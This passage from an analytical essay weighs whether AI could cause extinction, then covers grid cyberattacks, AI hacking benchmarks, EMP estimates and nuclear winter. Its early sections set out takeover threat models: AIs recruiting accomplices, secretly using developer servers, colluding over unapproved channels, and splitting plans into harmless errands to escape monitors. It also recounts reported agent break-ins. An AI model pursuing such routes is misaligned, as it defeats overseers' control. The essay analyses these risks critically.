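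The average effect may be the wrong measure of an AI's ability to recruit accomplices, though. An AI only as persuasive as a good debater could hold millions of conversations at once and keep only the few people who responded best. Yudkowsky and Soares point to users who demanded that OpenAI bring back a ChatGPT model it had withdrawn, although that model had only flattered them and had not been trying to win supporters. Loyalty of that kind requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what such people would do if the software asked for something serious.

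### Buying services and taking over computers

An agent that can pay can buy deliveries, advertising or computing power from companies instead of dealing with each worker individually. Karnofsky notes that customers can usually rent server time without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign the agreement digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. Luna used a credit card to stock a shop, which shows that ordinary suppliers will fill an agent's orders.

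Some transactions still require a human. Luna could not sign its own lease because the law required a human notary. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that agents could not dependably get past the identity checks for renting computing power. Karnofsky's answer is to have a human ally rent the servers and own the building, so that the authorities see only a person's property. This solves the identity problem, but the ally would know at least part of what is going on.

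The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got access to computers without paying for them. The incident supports two parts of Karnofsky's argument that were speculative when he wrote it: that AIs might operate on a developer's servers while appearing to do their assigned work, and that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. The July agents took over much of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, by Stuart Russell's account, and coordinated through their unapproved message channel. But one company was testing all of them, and their efforts centred on the test. The published accounts don't report that they held property or recruited anyone, and engineers regained control. The break-in shows that agents can reach a real organisation's computers without permission, but using stolen computing power to build up lasting resources in the physical world would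 require much more.

The unused email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November could have helped a blackmailer, and both Karnofsky's list and Yudkowsky and Soares's include blackmail. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the agent meant to blackmail anyone.

### Laboratories, connected machines and robots

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants who followed its instructions and had access to a biology laboratory. It would need less help from assistants if the laboratory accepted orders over the internet and used machines for the bench work.

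Their supplement cites real events as early signs of some other channels. In one, a language model accidentally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The supplement gives no such example for laboratories. The claim assumes that the assistants are competent and don't question the work, that suppliers and colleagues notice nothing, and that a design worked out on a computer succeeds in living material after few attempts. The last assumption is the most disputed, and it is separate from the question of how much current AI helps a person with biology.

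Stuxnet and the hijacked commercial robots have already shown that software can act in the physical world through connected machines. It is still uncertain how many machines one attacker could control at once, for how long, and what those machines can do.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a clever enough AI could make much better use of existing robots. Perlo and colleagues came close to the opposite view in 2025, when they found that robot hardware lagged behind AI models. If they are right, an AI that seized a warehouse full of robots would gain less than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, because better control can't give a robot stronger hands or a longer battery life. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to put AI in charge of fleets of robots voluntarily, in which case it wouldn't need to seize them.

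### Whether intelligence becomes power

The journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence and that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue human values, but he rejects the claim that a superhuman AI would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone. His review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, turns one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments against them. They say that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of what a process like evolution will produce. Lee replies that living things, battles and elections are also too complex to predict, so a superintelligence would have to run experiments like everyone else, and experiments are slow and often fail. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* makes a similar objection about products, which designers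 improve by building them, watching them fail and trying again.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would use advanced simulations, extract more from existing data, and design things with enough margin for error to work despite what it still didn't know. It would also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed research up greatly, but doubts that it would make things like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately cleverer than people. That seems right, because the reply shows how an AI could need fewer experiments, but not that it could do without them. Each experiment takes time, and people might notice it.

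Lee also argues that chess, where machines have long beaten people, is a poor guide to conflict. In chess, both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with almost nothing, against governments and companies that already hold the land, money and weapons. He points to the Manhattan Project physicists, who made the first atomic bombs possible. They were cleverer than the politicians they served, but power stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman.

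The physicists are a weaker example than they look, because they were few and weren't trying to take power. A commenter on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that although power within a group doesn't simply go to its cleverest members, groups that think better collectively generally prevail over others if they have physical opportunities to use that ability. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would be such a group. As for their poor starting position, he expects people to install AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including in vehicles and weapons, so the AIs would begin with whatever people had already handed over.

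Lee's remaining objection is that people would have AI too. A weak chess player can do well against a machine by running another copy of the same program and playing its moves. Lee expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, so it would likewise face humans advised by the second-best AI. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, writes that most AI safety researchers are less convinced than Yudkowsky and Soares that a single AI will rapidly outgrow everything else. Even *AI 2027*, a forecast she considers relatively extreme, predicts that several competing systems will become more capable over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving.

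Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among AIs fails if they side with each other. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection, because they think humans wouldn't know how to keep any of these systems on their side. Lee notes that developers can already change a model's behaviour with instructions or further training, and expects this to keep working. Kraus adds that the defending AIs might not need perfect alignment to prevent widespread collusion. In July, agents at one company cooperated on one set of tests, but that is weak evidence that systems from rival companies, with different training and instructions, would join forces against the people using them.

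### The accomplices a large plan needs

Every human helper might talk. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of helpers, which is about 82 per cent with 10 helpers, 13 per cent with 100 and 0.2 per cent with 300. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but at any plausible rate the chance of secrecy falls steeply as the number of helpers grows.

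Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. The comparison shows that a person can direct violence without being present. But those bosses built their organisations before they went to prison, and they were there because the authorities had caught them.

An AI could improve its odds by dividing a plan into harmless-looking errands, so that most helpers, like the courier, would have nothing to report. Dividing the plan would hide less from people who built weapons or ran a laboratory, and it would protect the AI only from detection by its helpers. Kraus suggests having cheap language models continuously read other AIs' outputs, emails and stored memories. A monitor that saw all the errands together might recognise a plan that no single courier could.

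A report to the police also matters only if the authorities act on it. Karnofsky imagines that AIs might eventually hold enough territory, weapons and human support that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Until then, secrecy would matter a great deal, and the AIs would need builders, suppliers and guards to reach that point.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI needs only a couple of human assistants, so it would largely avoid having to rely on many people, but only if it could do the kind of science that Lee doubts it could. Karnofsky's AIs need no extraordinary science, but they need land, servers, factories and weapons, which currently involve many people who could notice something wrong. He expects companies to reduce that number themselves by giving AI more of the work and control of more machines.

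## How much harm attacks on power grids and other networks can do

An AI without machines of its own could still attack the computers that run power stations, waterworks and hospitals, which people need to stay alive. Human attackers have broken into such computers many times. Those attacks, and a few large accidents, are the best evidence of how much damage an AI could do this way and how fast people would recover.

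### How a computer attack becomes physical damage

A cyber-physical attack is an attack on computers that damages or stops the equipment they control. In a power station or waterworks, sensors measure quantities such as pressure, speed or voltage. A small, rugged computer called a controller compares each measurement with a target and sends commands to actuators that open a valve or slow a motor. Operators watch on screens and step in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this arrangement an industrial control system.

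An attacker can send harmful commands after gaining access to the controllers, or hide what is happening after gaining access to the operators' screens, so that the operators do nothing or do the wrong thing. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a training event in which 16 teams defend real power-generation equipment against live attack. When a team makes a mistake, its turbines slow down, its breakers (the switches that cut off current) open or close, and generation may stop.

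Stopping a machine does much less harm than breaking it. An engineer can close an opened breaker in minutes, but replacing a burnt-out transformer can take years. Most equipment also has protective devices that shut it down before it breaks, much as interlocks on the Therac-20 radiation therapy machine kept its faulty software from overdosing patients.

Control systems are harder to attack than office networks in some ways and easier in others. An office network holds information, which a company with good backups can restore. A control system runs a physical process, so an attacker who wants to destroy something has to understand the plant as well as its software. A command that wrecks one pump may do nothing to another. Crude disruption can be easier, because industrial controls are much more sensitive than office networks to unexpected traffic, and even a failed attack can halt operations,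 according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* ("Artificial intelligence has become successful at attack plans"). Operators also struggle to install security updates, because they often have to stop the plant to do so.

### Attacks on equipment

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is still the clearest case of software being used to destroy machinery. It spread widely but acted only on the control systems of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It destroyed between 10 and 20 per cent of them, according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review of the published evidence. But it probably disrupted Iran's nuclear programme only briefly. Its makers had designed it for one kind of plant, so it would not have worked against a waterworks.

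The first blackout known to have been caused by a cyberattack happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies for between one and six hours. Engineers restored power by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. In December 2016 a second attack, on a substation near Kyiv, cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone.

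The 2019 review attributes the limited damage in 2015 to the Ukrainian grid not being fully automated. A similar attack could do more damage in richer countries. American electricity companies spend more than $1.4 billion a year replacing equipment that people can operate by hand with computerised equipment, according to the same review, so fewer of them could recover by hand as the Ukrainians did.

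The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, was broader. Its only aim was destruction, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams. The attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The grid company lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the Polish power system would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped. At a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to destroy the company's data. Someone had been exploring the plant's network for months beforehand.

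In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that the attackers had done more at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system, but the operators responded quickly and nobody lost heating. The campaign as a whole shows that determined attackers can reach dozens of energy sites in one day and still fail to cause a blackout.

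Some attacks in 2026 did more physical harm. Over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

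### Failures with one shared cause

The costliest incidents have spread through ordinary computers. In June 2017 NotPetya, a malicious program that made data unrecoverable, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk could not run many of its ports normally without the computers that tracked its containers, even though NotPetya damaged no cranes or ships.

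On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any attack, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers were mainly large organisations, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians needed days to repair many of the machines one by one.

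CrowdStrike's mistake matters to the argument about extinction because distance gave no protection against it. After a storm or an earthquake, neighbouring regions can send help, but a fault in shared software can appear on every continent within an hour. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same concern about AI, warning that institutions that depend on the same models could fail together. A single fault tends to have a single remedy, so once CrowdStrike had worked out how to repair one machine, technicians everywhere knew how to repair the rest. An intelligent attacker would try to prevent this by changing the attack as technicians repaired the damage.

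### Deaths when services stop

*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid's argument that the world had "never seen a cyber-attack kill a single human being". This is hard to disprove by pointing to a particular victim, because patients who die during an attack on a hospital were usually ill already, and nobody can be sure which of them would have lived. Researchers therefore compare the number of deaths during an attack with the number they would have expected without one.

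Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota, studied how hospital deaths change during attacks with ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. They compared hospitals under attack with hospitals that were not, looking at patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. Normally about 3 in 100 of these patients die in hospital. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. The true total is probably higher, because the estimate excludes patients with other insurance or none.

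Blackouts have killed more people, though the best-studied ones were accidents. In August 2003 a power line in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the failure spread, cutting off electricity to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2017), which warned of much worse, reported at least 11 deaths and a cost of about $6 billion. But the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared New York City's death records with the number expected for the time of year and found about 90 additional deaths in that city alone, an increase of 28 per cent. Early counts missed many of these deaths because they were caused by illness rather than accidents.

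The Texas blackout of February 2021 lasted longer and came in freezing weather. A winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies, and the grid's operators cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some for days, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. They later said it had come within five minutes of collapse. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. BuzzFeed News compared the state's total deaths with the expected number, as Anderson and Bell had done for New York, and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people. Both figures include people whom the cold or icy roads would have killed even without the blackout.

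In all these cases, help came from places that still had power, and electricity returned before most people ran out of food. These cases are therefore a poor guide to a year-long blackout.

### The claim that a year without power would kill nine in ten Americans

People who expect mass death from a long blackout often cite the US EMP Commission, which Congress set up to assess the danger from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground. It could damage electronics and power lines across a large part of a continent without hurting anyone directly.

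The figure of 90 per cent comes from an exchange about a novel at a hearing on 10 July 2008. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the then unpublished *One Second After*, in which a pulse shuts down the country's infrastructure and nine-tenths of the population die within a year. He asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether this was realistic. Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He added that the country had no experience of such a loss. He thought a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, the remaining tenth.

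A private, donation-funded task force then published the novel's number as the commission's own estimate, and a video later passed off the task force's report as a secret government document, Lead Stories (2023) found. *Popular Mechanics* dismissed the figure as taken from science fiction, and the novelist, William Forstchen, called the magazine's article fake news, according to NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the press. Each side is partly right, because the number did come from a novel, but a physicist who had led the official inquiry endorsed it and gave a reason.

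His reason is a guess about how many people the land could feed. It is not a calculation of how many would die, and *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* reports finding no published model behind the figure. Other statements from people close to the commission vary widely:

- The commission's own 2008 report warned that "many people will die" if large parts of the grid were lost for long, but the passage gives no number.
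- Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, put its estimate for a blackout of over a year in the tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more", according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*.
- James Woolsey, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee that there were essentially two estimates, of which nine in ten was the higher, as Power Magazine's *Expert* reported.

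The reasoning behind these estimates is sound. Electric pumps deliver water and carry away sewage, and people die after three or four days without water. Graham agreed at the hearing that an average city has about three days' food. Farms need electricity to pump water and fuel, and factories need it to make fertiliser. The share of Americans living on farms has fallen from nearly 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent now. Wood told Congress that the country no longer has the horses and mules that did the work before tractors, so a long blackout would mean a missed harvest and famine the following winter.

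For nine in ten people to die, much more would have to happen. The whole country would have to lose power at once and get almost none of it back for a year. Other countries would have to send little food, fuel or equipment. The government would have to fail to direct its remaining fuel and generators to waterworks and farms, and most people would have to be unable to move to places with food. Graham's comparison with a rural economy is also pessimistic. In 1900, when few homes had electricity, the United States had about 76 million people, two and a half times as many as he thought could survive.

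During the 2003 blackout, there were about 90 extra deaths in roughly two days in a city of 8 million. At that rate, a year-long blackout would lead to some 16,000 extra deaths, or about 0.2 per cent of the population. For 90 per cent to die in a year, the average death rate would have to be more than 400 times as high. Thirst, disease and hunger could certainly raise the rate enormously once supplies ran out, but whether they would raise it that much depends on the assumptions about repair and aid.

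Critics have also questioned whether an EMP could cause such a blackout. A nuclear test in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, 800 miles away, but only 1 per cent of them, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). The same article cites a commissioned study which estimated that a pulse would affect anywhere from about 5 to 70 per cent of systems. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* compares three studies of the slowest part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to transformers. One predicted little damage, another predicted the collapse of the entire American grid, and the third, funded by the electricity industry, predicted the loss of a few scattered transformers. The review suggests that readers tend to choose among the studies by which institution they trust.

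More importantly, a cyberattack might leave the grid's equipment intact. The commission feared a year-long blackout because an EMP might destroy large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. The review gives delivery times of one to two years for American units and nearly three years for imported ones. Graham said the 2003 blackout ended within two days because the grid's protective equipment worked properly and nothing broke. He named a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack as another threat of the same class as EMP, but no cyberattack has yet destroyed transformers on a large scale. Unless one did, engineers would mainly have to restart equipment that still worked.

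If a whole country went without power for a year, it would be reasonable to fear tens of millions of deaths. The 90 per cent figure is a guess about an extreme case, and nobody has shown that software alone could cause it.

### What AI adds

AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks during 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack. One range imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete. No model had completed it before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed with 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

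A second range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, though UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems. GPT-5.5 also failed. The Decoder reported that both models got stuck in the office network that leads to the controls. In May, Mythos completed Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which gave its figures as provisional.

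Simulations leave out real machinery, so they can't show everything an attack would involve. The American contractor Booz Allen included real machinery in a test in its own laboratory. Its engineers built a copy of a factory network from hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and gave the AI models almost no information about it. The models achieved all eight goals the engineers set, including taking control of the arm and moving it, according to Help Net Security. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network into the part that ran the machinery. Security measures slowed the models down, but the models often found another way in.

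A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, but a single run did what used to take several specialists days. The models had to wait for human approval before they moved anything, and the factory was a copy with no staff trying to keep it running.

AISI published its hardest test so far on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-protected simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy is an office network with no power equipment. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. AISI's staff, who had spent five months building the network, called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

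The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than its designers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

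In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, its highest risk category, and said Astra was its first model to reach that level. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Both definitions concern the ability to break in, and neither requires an attack to destroy equipment or kill anyone, so the rating does not establish that Astra could cause a catastrophe.

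Planning an attack and carrying it out are also different abilities. The security company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, but achieved full success in only 18 to 32 per cent of cases, Yeniçağ reported. Some plans omitted essential steps or relied on access the attacker didn't have. Frenos sells security, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but it said it had not shown AI choosing or attacking targets without human direction.

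In a real attack, an intruder who used mainly Anthropic's Claude explored the networks of several Mexican government bodies and identified a route towards a water system's controls. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls, according to Help Net Security.

AI mainly removes the shortage of skilled attackers. Stuxnet and the attack on Poland took expert teams and long preparation, which limited how many places anyone could attack at once. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and takes a day, one attacker could prepare attacks on thousands of sites. Owners can use the same models to find and repair their weaknesses first, although an attacker needs only one that they missed. AI doesn't change the machinery, which still breaks only under certain conditions and which people can often work by hand.

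### From a blackout to extinction

The imagined events in the table would do far more harm than the real ones did. The last row assumes that the whole world loses power for a year and that nine in ten people worldwide die. The figures for imagined events use today's population.

| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on energy in Ukraine (2015 and 2016) and Poland (2025) | None known |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016 to 2021 | 42 to 67 Medicare patients |
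| Blackout of 2003, New York City only | About 90 |
| Texas storm and blackout of 2021 | 246 to about 700 |
| Imagined year-long US blackout, Wood's figure | Tens of millions or more |
| The same, with nine in ten dead | About 300 million |
| Imagined year-long global blackout, with nine in ten dead | About 7.5 billion |

Even the smallest imagined toll is more than ten thousand times the toll in Texas, and no real event falls between them. Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, considers the largest plausible AI incidents much closer to the upper rows. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he cites earlier work with a colleague that modelled such incidents on past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters. Some would cost billions of dollars or more, but all would fall "well below the threshold of a national or global catastrophe". This is reassuring about the kinds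 of event that have already happened, but modelling based on past disasters is little help in estimating the harm from an attack unlike any of them.

Extinction would require more than the last row of the table describes. If nine in ten people died, more than 800 million would remain, about as many as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. Humans lived without electricity for almost all of their history, and hundreds of millions still do. Many of them grow or catch much of their own food and draw water by hand. They would suffer if trade, medicines and fertiliser disappeared, but a power cut in a distant city would not starve them all.

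To kill everyone, a blackout would have to last for years and reach everywhere. The longest blackout caused by a cyberattack on a grid lasted hours. No single grid supplies the world, and countries differ in the equipment they use and in how many people can work it by hand. CrowdStrike's failure shows that a fault in shared software can spread across borders, but more than 99 per cent of Windows computers kept running.

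Repair would also have to fail in every country, even after engineers understood what had happened. An attacker could wreck equipment that takes years to replace, or keep attacking whatever engineers repaired. But engineers can disconnect a substation from outside networks and run it by hand, as the Ukrainians did. After that, software can no longer reach it, and someone or something would have to physically stop the engineers.

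Finally, food production would have to fail even for people who farm and fish without electricity. A blackout alone could not cause that. The attack would have to set off something else that destroyed crops or killed people directly, such as a nuclear war that darkened the sky or a disease that reached remote villages.

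## How destructive nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens could be

A nuclear war, a much hotter climate or a new disease could harm even people whom a blackout would leave unharmed. Comparing AI with these hazards requires knowing how bad each could get without AI.

In the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone at once, if the few survivors could not sustain themselves or have children. For extinction to happen, people would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

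### Deaths from nuclear explosions

Nuclear weapons kill first by heat, blast and radiation. The two bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The world's arsenals peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and had shrunk to about 12,500 by 2023, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. The United States and Russia held nearly nine-tenths of them.

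The best-known estimates of what a nuclear war would do now come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues. They estimate that 27 million people would die directly if India and Pakistan used 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. If the United States, its allies and Russia fought with 4,400 larger weapons, 360 million would die directly, or about 4 per cent of the people alive today.

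Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who worked on that study, thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. He expects fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down afterwards, to kill about a tenth as many. These estimates come from CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University. On his figures, explosions and fallout together would leave most of humanity alive, including nearly everyone in countries that were not attacked.

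### Soot, cooling and famine

The danger to those countries comes from smoke. Burning cities produce soot, and an intense enough fire can lift it into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. The dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, which rises and carries them higher. The soot can therefore stay up for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Scientists who first modelled this in the early 1980s called the result nuclear winter.

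Parts of this process have happened on a small scale. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, warmed in the sunlight, climbed higher and circled the world for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest war scenario that Xia's team studied started with 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much.

Xia's team ran six scenarios. The first five represent wars between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, attackers strike American, Russian, European, Japanese and Chinese targets. A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tonnes of TNT.

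| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
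| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The figures in the last column come from several linked models. A climate model calculated how much each amount of soot would dim and cool the Earth. A crop model used the resulting weather to calculate harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, and a third model calculated ocean fish catches. The researchers then added up the calories left in each country. In the simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, average temperatures over farmland fell by nearly 15°C at worst. For comparison, the Earth as a whole was about 5°C cooler than now in the last ice age. Crop production fell by about 90 per cent three to four years after the war.

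To estimate deaths from the lost calories, Xia's team had to assume how people would behave. These figures assume that people finish their stored food in the first year, that all international trade in food stops, and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. They also assume that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive on, and gives the rest nothing.

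The assumption about trade matters a lot in the smaller wars. Xia's team calculated that ending trade in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, would have left about 5 per cent of people, roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more than starve in the smallest war scenario, where animal feed diverted to people makes up for some of the loss. If countries shared food equally, gave all their feed crops to people and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In the largest war, most countries would have too little food to keep people alive even at rest.

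The calculation leaves out some ways of coping, such as planting hardier crops and growing mushrooms or seaweed for food. When the 1815 eruption of the Tambora volcano chilled the following summer, farmers in New England adapted by selling animals they could no longer feed and eating fish they had thought unpalatable. The calculation also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make farming harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices and break water and power systems far from any explosion, when people would most need their governments to work.

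Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* ("A nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia could alter"), describes a more recent simulation, in which researchers at the University of Exeter set the war on that border and also used 5 million tonnes of soot. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5°C. The disruption lasted about six years, and roughly 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot came down in the southern hemisphere. Like Xia's team, the Exeter researchers chose the amount of soot as a starting point, so their result can't show that a war would send up that much.

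### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree most about the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated in detail the fires from a war between India and Pakistan (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it, and the world cooled only slightly and briefly, mainly around the Arctic, with no nuclear winter. An earlier team, from Rutgers, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had found severe global cooling.

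*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the groups' opposite conclusions to differences in how they estimated the soot and what kind of fire they expected. In a firestorm, many fires merge, and the hot air rises in a single powerful column that can carry soot very high. Where there is less to burn, a fire may instead move with the wind in a line, with a weaker plume. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not.

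Alan Robock, a member of Xia's team who also signed the 2023 statement on AI, and his colleagues argued that the Los Alamos work assumed too little fuel and too much wind, ended the simulation too soon, and left out the heat that water vapour gives off as it condenses into cloud, which helps a plume rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists answered the objection about fuel with new simulations across a range of fuel loads. They said their winds, at 2.4 metres per second, were below the firestorm threshold. They accepted that the heat from condensation needed more work.

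A simple product shows why the two groups can end up so far apart. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is

*A* × *F* × *b* × *e* × *s*

where *A* is the area that burns, *F* is the weight of burnable material on each square kilometre, *b* is the share of it that burns, *e* is the soot from each tonne burned, and *s* is the share of the soot that gets into the stratosphere. If every factor were half of what a researcher assumed, the soot would be one thirty-second of the original estimate. That would cut the 150 million tonnes in Xia's largest war to less than 5 million, below the amount in the smallest. None of these factors is well known for a modern city, which may contain more concrete and less wood than the Japanese cities of 1945.

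The war could cause a serious nuclear winter without igniting every target. A commenter on *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that about 100 firestorms might be enough. The same commenter objects to averaging the two groups' results, because only one group's model produces a full firestorm. That seems right, since if only one model describes a typical burning city, the average of the two wouldn't describe a realistic outcome.

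Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, sees institutional interests behind the dispute. University scientists have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back, which weakens the case for the weapons the laboratories build. But the early nuclear winter researchers also wanted to warn the public, and Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral. The division is also less clear than he suggests, because in 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, found that the effect on climate depended largely on how much fuel there was to burn, and that with enough fuel the soot could rise high and stay up for years.

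Congress asked for an independent review, and the US National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review contains no modelling of its own and excludes fallout. Its committee concluded that the effects of a given war are still very uncertain, especially how the fires would behave and how human societies would respond. Ross notes that the committee mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. The studies it reviewed largely agreed that the Earth would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they disagreed about whether that much soot would get there.

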